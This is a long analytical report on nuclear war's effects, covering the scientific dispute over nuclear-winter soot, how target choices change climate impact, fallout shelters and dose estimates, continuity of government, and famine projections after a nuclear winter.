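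Estimates of how long the soot stays up also vary. When modellers put 5 million tonnes of soot just below the stratosphere, about two-thirds of the soot that entered the stratosphere took two to three years to clear in one model and eight years in another.

The physics of the last steps, in which soot blocks sunlight and temperatures fall, is more certain. According to the National Academies, each million tonnes of soot still aloft in the second year reduces sunlight at the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre, from a global average of roughly 185. In the most complete climate models, an initial 5 million tonnes consistently reduces sunlight by about 10 watts per square metre and makes the worst year about 1.4°C colder than normal. Land between 30 and 60 degrees north would cool more, by 1.5 to 5°C in summer. The soot would also damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light.

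### The dispute over soot

A 1983 study by Richard Turco, Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues made nuclear winter famous. Most later studies predicted less extreme cooling but still found that a superpower war could cool the whole planet. Interest faded after the Cold War until 2007, when Robock, Toon and colleagues published simulations of a much smaller war. In these, India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities, and 5 million tonnes of soot rise into the upper atmosphere. In 2019, Toon and colleagues simulated a war between the same countries with up to 250 warheads, some larger than the Hiroshima bomb, and one of their simulations used 27 million tonnes of soot. For a war between the United States and Russia, the group has used 150 million tonnes, which would cool the world by close to 10°C, more than at the coldest point of the last ice age.

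Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, modelled the smaller war in 2018, simulating the fire itself rather than assuming how much soot would rise. They assumed there was little fuel to burn, arguing that Indian and Pakistani cities are largely concrete and would not burn like Hiroshima or Hamburg. They also assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot, which is far more than any real fire produces. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, of which about 0.8 million entered the stratosphere, but the cooling was still slight. The National Academies committee expects that with soot yields measured in real fires, the effect would be indistinguishable from ordinary changes in the weather.

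Robock, Toon and a colleague objected in a 2019 comment that the Los Alamos team had simulated an area with too little fuel for a firestorm. Reisner's team replied with further simulations and stood by its conclusion. A 2020 study at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, helps explain the disagreement. The simulated smoke rose high enough to affect the climate when the area held about 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, but with 10 kilograms it stayed low, rain removed it, and global temperatures did not change.

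The two sides hardly disagree about how soot would affect the climate. When Reisner's team put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height that Robock and Toon had assumed, it got similar cooling. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* calls the science of nuclear winter "shoddy", which seems fair for the research on fires but too harsh for the rest. It is unclear whether anyone outside the region would notice the cooling from a hundred small bombs. The danger is harder to dismiss if hundreds of larger warheads hit cities, because even a small share of the smoke could then amount to several million tonnes.

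Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists' opinions have tended to follow their employers. University scientists have mostly found severe cooling, and scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross suspects the laboratories have an interest in keeping a nuclear first strike thinkable. The university researchers have political hopes too. Many of them think their results make a first strike pointless, because smoke from the enemy's burning cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests even if nobody fired back, which they call "self-assured destruction". Since both camps have motives, it makes more sense to look at their fuel estimates than at their employers. Ross's more useful complaint is that the laboratories have far greater resources but don't work with the university groups, so nobody has run both sets of assumptions in a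 joint study.

### The National Academies report and the UN panel

The National Academies committee chose not to try to settle the argument. It ran no simulations, left out radioactive fallout as its instructions required, and did not predict what any particular war would do to the climate. It concluded that many earlier studies had assumed wars too large for today's arsenals, and that countries would probably use about half their weapons. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people and economies would respond.

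Its main recommendation was that several teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. It also called for experiments on urban fires and better maps of what could burn in cities. At the launch, the academies urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Planners could also use the maps to identify and avoid the targets that would produce the most soot.

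The 2026 discussions have barely narrowed the range. *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned about nuclear weapons, describes a June meeting where speakers reviewed results consistent with the older modelling. The speakers added that fish stocks would suffer too, so fishing could do little to replace lost crops, and that shortages could spread through world trade.

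The United Nations is preparing its own assessment of the effects of nuclear war, its first since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an independent panel of 21 experts, which first met in 2025 and is due to publish in 2027. Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026) covers an April 2026 meeting where the panel's chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, described its task. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments, scientists and campaigners in New York on 30 April. *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists further sessions scheduled for mid-September in Geneva.

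The panel will have to persuade nuclear-armed governments that it started with an open mind. The Japan Times reported that the panel's co-deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb, told reporters after its first meeting that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", a claim that goes well beyond the evidence.

### How soot depends on the targets

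In the largest scenario the National Academies committee proposed for future modelling, the United States and Russia use 2,000 warheads, 400 of them in or next to cities. The committee did not estimate the soot, so the following example assumes that each warhead on a city sends 25,000 tonnes above the weather and each warhead elsewhere sends 250 tonnes. The cooling figures use the committee's rule of thumb for small amounts of soot, 0.27°C per million tonnes, except in the first row, where the effect begins to level off.

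| War | Warheads | On or beside cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Cooling in the worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large scenario | 2,000 | 400 | 10.4 | 2–3°C |
| Half the warheads, same mix of targets | 1,000 | 200 | 5.2 | 1.4°C |
| One side spares cities, the other doesn't | 2,000 | 200 | 5.5 | 1.5°C |
| Both spare cities, except for 100 military targets inside them | 2,000 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.8°C |
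| Both spare cities and every target inside them | 2,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1°C |
| Small arsenals aimed only at cities | 200 | 200 | 5.0 | 1.4°C |

In this example, 200 warheads aimed at cities produce ten times as much soot as 2,000 aimed elsewhere. The figure of 25,000 tonnes is closer to what Robock and Toon assume than to what Los Alamos assumes. If Los Alamos is right, all the amounts would be far smaller, and even the first war might barely affect the climate. The wars that burn the most cities would still produce the most soot.

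The table assumes that every warhead used on a city produces the same amount of soot. In a real war, the 300th such warhead would usually add less soot than the third, because cities differ in how much burnable material they contain, and much of a city's material would already be burning when a second warhead hit it.

Fires also have something like a fuel threshold. A district with plenty of fuel may produce a firestorm whose smoke reaches the stratosphere, but with half as much fuel, rain may wash the smoke out within days. Choosing a slightly less built-up target could then remove nearly all of the climate effect instead of half.

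At the other extreme, modest restraint in the worst wars would help the climate very little, because once soot blocks most of the sunlight, adding more makes little difference. The National Academies committee fitted a curve to the published simulations. If 70% of the soot is still aloft in the second year, the curve gives a loss of sunlight of about 10 watts per square metre for 5 million tonnes of soot, 76 watts for 50 million and 116 watts for 150 million. Cutting the soot by two-thirds, from 150 million tonnes to 50 million, would therefore restore only about a third of the lost sunlight.

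### What planners could change

*Withholding attacks on cities* removes most of the soot in the example. It would also save a great many people from blast, fire and fallout, whoever is right about nuclear winter. Official estimates from 1979 suggest that American deaths would fall by about 70% to 77% if an attack left out economic and population targets. The case for sparing cities for the sake of other countries, however, depends largely on the soot dispute.

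*Avoiding military targets inside cities* is harder, because command posts, ports, airfields and arms factories are often there. In the committee's scenario for a war between the United States and China, 180 of the 400 warheads explode in or next to urban areas, even though most of the targets in its scenarios are military. Even a target described as military can be largely a city, as Hiroshima was. The American committee that chose it in 1945 called it an "important depot and port of embarkation" surrounded by an industrial city, in a document quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb*. Planners could leave military targets in cities alone, use conventional missiles against them, or strike them only after everything else had failed.

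*Lower yields* mean smaller fires. Heat spreads out with distance, so in clear air the area a weapon can ignite is roughly proportional to its yield. A 100-kiloton warhead would ignite about a fifth of the area that a 500-kiloton one would. It would still put heavy blast pressure on buildings within 1.3 kilometres, compared with 2.2 kilometres for the larger weapon, so a missile accurate enough to land well within 1.3 kilometres of a building could still destroy it. But if planners replaced one large warhead with five small ones, the total area ignited would be about the same. A president may also be more willing to use smaller weapons.

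Changing the *height of burst* would help less. An explosion at ground level would probably start fewer distant fires, because buildings and hills block more of its heat, but it also throws up radioactive dust that can kill people far downwind. An explosion high enough to avoid both fires and dust would not destroy the target.

*Capping arsenals* works even if leaders abandon every plan to be careful. In 1986 the international study group SCOPE treated a war with more than 12,000 warheads as plausible. The committee's largest scenario today has 2,000, mainly because the United States and Russia have scrapped most of their Cold War weapons. But the last row of the table shows the weakness of a cap on its own. A country with few warheads can't hope to destroy an enemy's silos, so it has usually relied on threatening cities. If every warhead might hit a city, all sides together could fire no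 more than 40 if the soot is to stay below 1 million tonnes. Neither Washington nor Moscow is close to considering such a low limit. A higher cap would help the climate mainly if countries also changed their targets.

Sparing cities can also conflict with the measures discussed earlier. Missile silos are among the targets that would produce the least soot, because most are in thinly populated areas, but targeting them gives an enemy the strongest reason to fire first. Moving warheads from cities to silos would therefore reduce the soot from a war but might make the war more likely. Firing fewer warheads, or aiming them at military bases far from both cities and nuclear forces, would avoid this conflict.

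### Whether restraint would last

Target lists are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much restraint there already is. A 25-year-old estimate by NRDC (2001), an environmental group, put the American list at about 2,500 targets, some 2,000 of them in Russia. In 2013 the Pentagon told Congress that the United States would not intentionally target civilian populations, and a footnote in the National Academies report describes targeting cities for their own sake as outdated in American strategy. Neither statement shows how many approved military targets are in cities.

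A rival couldn't verify a promise to spare cities, because crews can load new targets into a missile in minutes. Limits on the number of warheads are much easier to check, but New START, which provided for inspections, has expired.

The other side might also burn cities regardless. That objection would be fatal to most agreements between enemies, but it is weaker here because soot from both sides' attacks mixes in the same atmosphere. In the example, if only one side spares cities, total soot is still nearly halved. Some of the smoke from burning Russian cities would drift over American farms, so the United States would gain from sparing those cities whatever Russia did, and Russia would likewise gain from sparing American ones. Restraint by one side would not protect its own cities from the enemy's warheads.

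Sparing enemy cities could also give the enemy a reason to do the same. In 1962 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed aiming first at military forces while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities, which would give Moscow a strong incentive to leave American cities alone. But critics thought this looked like preparation for a first strike, and McNamara soon placed more emphasis on "assured destruction", the ability to kill a large part of the Soviet population in retaliation.

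### Whether the threat to cities is what deters

The opinion column in The Cipher Brief argues for keeping that threat. Its author contends that nuclear weapons are still weapons of terror, as they were in 1945, and that this terror stops anyone from using them on a country that could strike back with its own. Leaders who expected a nuclear war to spare their cities and the climate might fear it less.

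Under the break-even rule, if both sides spared cities and this cut deaths by about 70%, the chance of war would have to more than triple to cancel the benefit. A rise that large seems unlikely, because a country that spares cities at the start of a war can still destroy them later. Nobody can verify a promise to spare cities, which makes it a poor subject for a treaty but also limits how much it could weaken deterrence, since an enemy would still have to fear for its cities. The argument about terror is stronger for small nuclear powers, which may have no other threat that would stop a much larger enemy.

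The laws of war give cities some protection, but it has gaps. Under customary law, armed forces may not attack civilians as such, and may not attack a military target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also forbids attacking civilians in reprisal, but the United States never ratified it, and Britain and France declared that its new rules don't apply to nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake.

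An oil refinery that supplies an army is usually a lawful target, but burning oil can give off about 40 to 50 grams of soot per kilogram, at least five times as much as an average burning building. The smoke may stay fairly low, as the 1983 study assumed. Still, a plan that satisfied every military lawyer could darken the sky, unless the lawyers also counted people who might go hungry in other countries. They have little reason to do so while the Pentagon leaves nuclear winter out of its planning.

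Most ethical traditions hold that deliberately killing civilians in war is wrong even when the enemy has done it first. The American Catholic bishops applied this principle to nuclear weapons in 1983 and rejected attacks on population centres, even in retaliation for attacks on American cities. Defenders of threatening cities answer that the threat is meant to prevent a war in which far more people would die. That justifies at most making the threat, because burning the enemy's cities after deterrence has failed can no longer prevent the war. It may also kill people in countries that had no part in the war.

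## Shelters, fallout protection and continuity of government

Even a country that spares enemy cities may explode warheads upwind of them. Some governments have therefore built shelters for their people. A nuclear explosion harms people in four main ways:

- *Blast* knocks down buildings and throws people and debris about. Stopping it takes a strong underground room with heavy doors and air vents that close.
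- *Heat* travels in straight lines, so any solid wall blocks it, though the fires it starts can kill people behind the wall.
- *Initial radiation* comes from the explosion itself within about a minute. Thick earth or concrete absorbs most of it. With large warheads, blast and heat usually reach further.
- *Fallout* is radioactive dust, mostly from explosions at or near the ground. It can drift for hundreds of kilometres and takes from minutes to many hours to come down.

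A *blast shelter* is meant to protect people from a nuclear explosion's blast, heat, initial radiation and fallout. A *fallout shelter* only has to put enough heavy material between people and the radioactive dust outside, so an ordinary basement may do.

### How fast fallout fades

Survive (1968), an American civil defence journal, defined the *protection factor* as the radiation reading outside divided by the reading inside. About 6 centimetres of concrete, or 9 of packed earth, halves the radiation from fallout. In the journal's examples, the ground floor of a concrete-block house with brick facing has a factor of about 4. People inside can raise this to 12 by piling heavy material upstairs, around the walls and on a table, then sitting under the table. The ground floor of a new courthouse in Florida had a factor of 50 to 60.

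Fallout also weakens quickly. Its radiation drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If very heavy fallout measures 3 sieverts an hour outdoors one hour after the explosion, the reading falls to about 0.3 after 7 hours, 0.03 after 49 hours and 0.003 after two weeks. A dose of about 4 sieverts within a few days kills roughly half the people who get no treatment.

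To get the total dose, one adds up the radiation over time. The rule corresponds closely to a rate of R × t^−1.2, where R is the reading at one hour and t is the number of hours since the explosion. The dose from hour 1 to hour t is then

5 × R × (1 − t^−0.2)

The outdoor dose over the two days from hour 1 to hour 49 is 2.7 × R, or 8.1 sieverts. The indoor dose is the outdoor dose divided by the protection factor. The factors for the wooden house and the basement are typical values.

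| Where someone spends the two days | Protection factor | Dose (sieverts) | Likely result without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 1 | 8.1 | Almost certain death |
| Wooden house | 3 | 2.7 | Radiation sickness, some deaths |
| Brick-faced house | 4 | 2.0 | Radiation sickness, few deaths |
| Basement of a house | 10 | 0.8 | Little sickness, more cancer later |
| Under the table in the brick-faced house | 12 | 0.7 | Little sickness, more cancer later |
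| The courthouse | 50 | 0.2 | No sickness, slightly more cancer later |

About 60% of the two-day dose comes in the first six hours, so going out early to look for relatives or drive away is the worst mistake. But two days of shelter may not be enough. Someone who left the basement after two days and lived outdoors in the same place for the next two weeks would receive another 2.3 sieverts, so they would need to leave the area or keep spending most of the day inside.

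The rule assumes a single explosion whose fallout has all landed. Rain can concentrate the fallout in a few places, and a second explosion would add more.

### The Nagasaki tunnels

The best evidence that shelters can work close to a nuclear explosion comes from Nagasaki, where people had dug tunnels into the hillsides. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, the US Strategic Bombing Survey's summary, says that about 400 people were in the tunnels when the bomb fell and that they escaped injury unless they were exposed in the entrance. But the investigators' original account, the Survey's *Field Report Covering Air-Raid Protection and Allied Subjects in Nagasaki, Japan* (1947), attributes the figure to local officials, who estimated that about 300 of the 400 were unharmed or only slightly hurt. About a quarter of the people inside may therefore have been badly hurt or killed.

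How badly people were hurt depended greatly on where they stood. In a tunnel about 200 yards from the centre of the explosion, a woman with her back to the entrance suffered burns on her legs and arm, while people further in were unhurt. Everyone outside burned to death. At about 800 yards, the blast drove a protective wall into the entrances of another tunnel and killed about 15 people standing there. About 20 others, in the passage between the entrances, had only slight injuries. The investigators found that no tunnel had collapsed, including those without timber supports.

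The tunnels would have saved many more people if the warning had come in time. The city had planned places for about 75,000 people, and the bomb killed 35,000 to 40,000. An earlier alarm had ended at 8:30 that morning, the bomb exploded at 11:02, and the next alarm sounded at 11:09.

This is strong evidence about blast and heat, although it relies on a few survivors' stories and an official guess. Blast distances grow only with the cube root of a weapon's power, so a 300-kiloton warhead exploding at a suitable height would put roughly the same pressure on a tunnel 500 yards away as the Nagasaki bomb did at 200. But the tunnels provide little evidence about fallout or firestorms, because the Nagasaki bomb exploded too high to leave much fallout nearby and no firestorm followed.

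### One bomb or a thousand

Computer models suggest that sheltering would greatly reduce fallout casualties after a single nuclear explosion. In 2010 Brooke Buddemeier of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presented estimates for a terrorist bomb in Los Angeles. If people a mile or more away took no shelter, fallout would kill or injure 285,000 of them. Sheltering in cars would cut this to 125,000, and sheltering in shallow basements would cut it to 45,000. Hardly anyone would receive a significant dose in an underground garage or the middle of a large office building.

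In 2014 Michael Dillon, also at Livermore, calculated when people in a poor shelter should move to a better one. If the better shelter is less than about five minutes away, they should go at once. If it is about fifteen minutes away, they should wait for the most intense radiation to fade, but leave within half an hour of the explosion. Both studies assume that the rest of the country is intact and can send help.

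For a large war, the best figures in Survive are from 1962, for an attack of 10,000 megatons on the United States. That is far more explosive power than Russia could deliver today, but the pattern still matters:

| Targets | Survivors without shelters | With fallout shelters | With blast shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military only | 28% | About 80% | Not given |
| Military and civilian | 11% | About 30% | About 85% |

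Fallout shelters are cheap, and they help most when the attacker spares cities, because most of the deaths then come from fallout. In such a war they cut deaths from 72% of the population to 20%, so under the break-even rule the chance of war would have to rise by about 260% to cancel the benefit. If the attacker also hits cities, they cut deaths only from 89% to 70%, and a 27% rise would cancel the benefit.

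The 85% for blast shelters is probably much too high for a real war. People would have to reach a shelter within minutes, and it would need breathable air. In the Hamburg firestorm of 1943, heat and carbon monoxide killed many people in basements that had not collapsed. The figures also exclude later deaths from hunger and disease. Sweden's civil defence agency, MCF, tells people in *Good to know about civil defence shelters* that they should be able to stay for at least three days but must bring their own food. In the example above, a person who left after three days and stayed outdoors for the next 24 hours would still receive about a third of a sievert in that time.

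### What countries have built

| Country | Shelters | Places | Share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 370,000 | More than 9 million | About 107% |
| Finland | 50,500 | 4.8 million | About 87% |
| Sweden | 64,000 | 7 million | About two-thirds |

Switzerland has required shelters since the 1960s. Reuters' *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* (2024) reports that all 9 million residents, including refugees, are guaranteed a place, but Newly Swissed notes that some cantons have fewer places than people. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population* reports that the Swiss use the shelters day to day as cellars, playrooms and club rooms.

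Developers who don't build a shelter pay a fee towards public ones. Spotmedia reported that the fee would rise from about $1,000 to more than $1,700 per place in 2026. At the higher price, places for 340 million Americans would cost almost $600 billion, and probably more if builders had to add them to existing houses.

Shelters also have to be maintained after they are built. The Swiss government plans to spend 220 million francs over 15 years on 200 larger bunkers and command posts, according to 112.ua's *Switzerland has actively undertaken the refurbishment of old bomb shelters*. Replacing old ventilation and filters in the wider network costs much more: $1.2 billion, or about $130 per resident, according to Newser's *Switzerland Decides It's Time to Upgrade Civilian Bunkers*. Swissinfo describes an official plan to give up private shelters with fewer than seven places, because nobody makes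 their ventilation units any more.

Finland began requiring shelters under apartment blocks and offices in the 1950s (Radio Canada International, *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them*, 2023). Helsinki has about 900,000 shelter places, enough for its residents and expected visitors. Owners must be able to get a shelter ready within 72 hours. IEU Monitoring (2025) reports that a government study of 245 inspections found a small number of shelters that would miss this deadline, often because of neglect. Sweden allows two days. Shelters in both countries may therefore still be filled with stored items, such as bicycles, if an attack comes by surprise, and they are much better suited to a war that follows weeks of tension.

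Other European countries are trying to add shelters. In June 2025 the head of Germany's civil protection office said that 580 public shelters remained, with places for about 0.5% of the population, and wanted to add a million places quickly in tunnels, metro stations and garages. Norway announced in 2025 that it would again require shelters in large new buildings, a requirement it dropped in 1998. Poland began requiring places of refuge in many new buildings in 2026, and Estonia's rule for large new buildings took effect that July. Adding a shelter to a new building is relatively cheap, but covering most people this way may take decades. The German plan is faster but gives less protection.

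### Why the superpowers gave up

President Kennedy began the largest American programme during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Congress, which had cut the civil defence budget every year, quickly approved $207 million, according to Time's *Civil Defense*. Steuart Pittman, the official in charge, was supposed to find fallout protection for everyone, mostly in existing buildings. Families rushed to build their own shelters and argued about whether they could turn neighbours away. Pittman later said that, at the peak, governments were ready to offer shelter to two-thirds of Americans. He resigned after three years, according to Popular Science's *7 Of The Creepiest Cold War Fallout Shelters* (2013).

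Cost alone doesn't explain the failure, because fallout protection could be cheap. Building it into the Florida courthouse added $1,000 to the price, or 37 cents for each of 2,680 places. Blast protection cost much more. Engineers designed 245 miles of tunnels for Tucson, Arizona, a city with 18 missile sites around it, but nobody built them. They would have cost about $265 per resident, or close to $3,000 in today's money.

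Western analysts once feared that the Soviet civil defence programme was large enough to upset the nuclear balance. The historian Edward Geist, who has studied the programme in Russian archives, writes in an abstract that the Soviet Union had built significant numbers of shelters by 1962, but far too few to protect the population from an all-out attack (Sovietologist, *My Article on Soviet Civil Defense*, 2012). In 1986 the CIA estimated that there were places for 11.2% of city dwellers, and Geist thought this was about right (*How Many Bomb Shelters Were There in the USSR?*, 2010). Most of the others were supposed to leave for fallout shelters in the countryside in the days before a war, so the plan depended on advance warning.

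Geist concludes that domestic politics shaped both programmes more than strategy did. CISAC's *Armageddon Insurance* (2014) summarises the argument that each government's institutions pursued their own interests, sometimes against official doctrine. In the United States, Congress held back the money. In the Soviet Union, according to a review of Geist's book in Strategic Visions, policy was inefficient and poorly informed. If Geist is right, the two failures suggest that a programme needs steady support for decades, not that shelters can't work. Finland and Switzerland have kept up that support by making shelters part of ordinary building rules.

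### Futile or threatening

In a nuclear attack, a few days in a basement could save the life of someone downwind of a target, though basements were usually useless close to it. Many Americans in the early 1960s wrongly dismissed shelters altogether because they expected many bombs and little warning.

The opposite objection is that shelters work well enough to frighten an enemy, who may see them as preparation for a first strike. Brown, Gastil and colleagues (1965), in *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense*, replied that Soviet leaders would not expect an American president to rely on shelters to make losses acceptable, and that starting a nuclear war would still be one of their worst options. But the same study, which Herman Kahn co-wrote for the Pentagon's civil defence office, argued that shelters would help the United States in a crisis. If the Soviet Union expected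 90% casualties and the United States 50%, American negotiators would have the stronger position. This weakens the study's reply, because Soviet leaders who recognised that advantage in negotiations would be unlikely to ignore it when judging the risk of an American first strike.

Geist found little historical evidence for the strategic arguments against civil defence. This is some evidence against them, but neither superpower ever had enough shelters to test them properly. The danger of alarming an adversary also depends on the type of protection. Evacuating cities takes days and is easy to see from space, while people with a shelter under their building can wait until the last moment to walk downstairs. Regular drills would also make clearing out shelters look less alarming in a crisis.

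Pittman proposed treating civil defence as arms control, starting with technical exchanges between the superpowers, to reduce this suspicion. Brown and colleagues worked out a similar proposal, in which cooperation would let each side learn from the other's shelters and give officials practice in working together. They also suggested cutting offensive weapons while building up defences. Inspections could then be less strict, because a country with good shelters would have less to fear if the other side secretly kept some warheads.

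The superpowers never tried this. Their 1972 treaty limited missile defences but did not cover shelters. Technical exchanges would still cost little and give away few secrets, since details such as the thickness of a basement ceiling are not very sensitive. It would be harder to cut weapons at the same time, so that an attacker can't answer blast shelters with more warheads. Fallout shelters far from any target give an attacker less reason to respond.

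### Who governs afterwards

*Continuity of government* means keeping lawful leaders able to govern after an attack. People in shelters need someone to tell them when to come out, and a war can stop only if someone has the authority to stop it. Lewis's *The Mineshaft Gap* describes the lavish bunkers from which American and Russian leaders plan to fight a nuclear war. Successors who live in different cities would be cheaper to protect and harder to find.

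Under American law, the vice president is first in line to succeed the president, followed by the Speaker of the House, the senior senator of the majority party, and then the cabinet. Nearly all of them work in Washington. One cabinet member stays away from major gatherings, but this would not help if an attack came on an ordinary working day. The law also allows a newly elected Speaker to replace a cabinet member who has become acting president, so control of the nuclear forces could change hands twice during a war.

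Congress is more vulnerable than the presidency. Governors in most states can appoint replacement senators, but the Constitution requires elections to fill empty seats in the House of Representatives. From the early 1960s Congress had a secret bunker under a hotel in West Virginia, which closed after a newspaper revealed it in 1992. The president still had several bunkers. If only the executive branch survives an attack, there may be no one to approve its spending, question its orders or remove its leader.

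Plans from the Eisenhower years would have deliberately concentrated power. In a 1955 exercise, Eisenhower declared simulated martial law nationwide. In 1958 he secretly chose a small group of officials and businessmen to run emergency agencies for food, transport, housing, communications and other parts of the economy. Two were executives at the broadcaster CBS, one of whom was to run censorship. Officials also drafted orders that would have let the president detain people considered dangerous and suspend their right to challenge their detention in court.

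Much of this was planned because someone would have to ration fuel and requisition trucks within hours of an attack, and Congress might be unable to meet. The plans were much weaker on how these powers would end. A president could have kept them until the emergency was over, and would have decided when that was.

After the attacks of September 2001, two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, set up a commission on continuity of government. In 2003 it recommended a constitutional amendment that would allow temporary appointments to the House of Representatives if many members died or could not serve. In 2009 it proposed adding people outside Washington to the presidential line of succession and removing congressional leaders from it.

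In 2004 the House voted 353 to 63 against a constitutional amendment to allow temporary appointments to vacant seats, largely because members wanted every representative to be elected. Congress instead required faster elections, which states must normally hold within 49 days if more than 100 seats are vacant. This might work after an attack on Washington alone, but after an all-out war many states would have no voter rolls, post or electricity, and the most important decisions would have to be made long before day 49. A House rule now lets a small number of surviving members do business, but a handful of people from a few states would have a weak claim to represent the country.

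Germany's constitution covers this more fully. If parliament can't meet during an attack, a joint committee of 48 members from its two chambers takes its place. The committee can pass laws but can't change the constitution. Parliament can repeal those laws once it can meet, and they expire no later than six months after the state of defence ends. Elections delayed by the war must also be held within a fixed time afterwards.

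Other countries could copy these limits at little cost. Legislators could name temporary replacements in advance, as some American states already allow. Emergency powers could lapse after, say, 60 days unless a legislature renewed them. Judges in several regions could be given authority to rule on who is in charge. Governments would need to publish these rules before a war so that soldiers, governors and foreign leaders could recognise a lawful successor. A surviving leader with an army might ignore the rules, but officers would at least know that orders given under expired powers were illegal.

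## Feeding people after a nuclear winter

People who survive in shelters could still starve, because after a large nuclear war there might be too little food almost everywhere. Blast, fire and fallout mostly kill people in or near the countries at war, but a nuclear winter could ruin harvests even in countries that were not attacked. Scientists disagree about how much soot there would be, so every famine estimate is based on an assumed amount.

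### How soot becomes famine

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University, with Robock, Toon and other colleagues, published the famine estimates that most later work relies on. For six amounts of soot, they used a climate model to estimate light, temperature and rain in the following years. They then used a crop model to estimate yields of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and assumed that other crops would suffer the same average loss. They used a fishery model to estimate the catch at sea.

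Xia and colleagues calculated how much food each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten everything in storage. They assumed that international food trade stops and that half the grain now used as animal feed goes to people. They also assumed that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to everyone else. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. In the last, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also struck.

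| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Killed by the explosions | Without food in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

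Hunger threatens 9 to 18 times as many people as the explosions kill. The last figure is out of a world population of 6.7 billion, because the food data are from 2010. Eating everything that households throw away would lower it only to 5.1 billion. Livestock policy also makes little difference in the worst case, where the world's food supply falls by 81% if farmers keep their herds as usual and by 77% if half the feed goes to people. It makes more difference with 47 million tonnes of soot, where the food supply falls by 49% and 37% respectively.

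The cold would do the most damage far from the equator. If a war put 27 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, India and Pakistan would lose less than 10% of their calories from the main crops and fish, leaving aside the destruction from the war itself. The nuclear powers further north, including Russia, China and the United States, would lose 30% to 86%. Several of those countries are major grain exporters, so importers in Africa and the Middle East would go hungry too. Australia and New Zealand would do best.

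The smaller estimates depend heavily on the assumption about trade. By the same method, ending all food trade in 2010 would have left about 5% of people, or 350 million, without enough food even with no war. That is more than the 255 million in the 5-million-tonne case, so that estimate depends more on the trade assumption than on the soot. With 5 million tonnes of soot, everyone could eat if countries shared food equally. Equal sharing would be enough even with 47 million tonnes if all feed grain went to people and households wasted no food. With 150 million tonnes, no way of sharing would be enough, and people would need new sources of food.

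Xia and colleagues did not account for new foods or changes in farming, which would lower their estimates of deaths from famine. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would raise the estimates, and used only one crop model.

### What newer crop research adds

Newer models give similar crop losses. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, simulated six crops and found that calorie production would fall by 23% in the worst year with 16 million tonnes of soot, 53% with 47 million and 85% with 150 million. Shi, Montes and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, found that maize production would fall by 7% with 5 million tonnes and 80% with 150 million, and would take 7 to 12 years to recover. Extra ultraviolet light could reduce maize production by another 7%,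 with the worst damage six to eight years after the war. The agreement between studies counts for less because much of the research builds on the same few climate simulations. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still takes its famine figures from Xia and colleagues.

Researchers had developed the crop models for today's climate or a warmer one, and nobody had checked them against plants grown in a simulated nuclear winter until *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) did so. The researchers grew wheat, potatoes and canola, a kind of rapeseed, in chambers with the light and temperature expected after an extreme war. In tropical conditions wheat yielded about 60% of today's world average, and the other two crops did reasonably well. In temperate conditions the wheat stems collapsed under their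 own weight. The researchers could still gather grain by hand, but a combine harvester would have recovered much less. The crop models don't include this failure, so they may overestimate harvests in temperate countries. The experiment was tiny, though, with three pots of wheat for each watering level in the tropical chamber and single pots of the other crops.

### What people could eat, and when

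The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit, has done much of the research on preventing such a famine. Its most complete study is *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, by Rivers, Hinge and colleagues. They modelled the 150-million-tonne winter month by month and assumed each person needs 2,100 calories a day. They say the study can be read as a best case. ALLFED paid for it and employs nearly all its authors.

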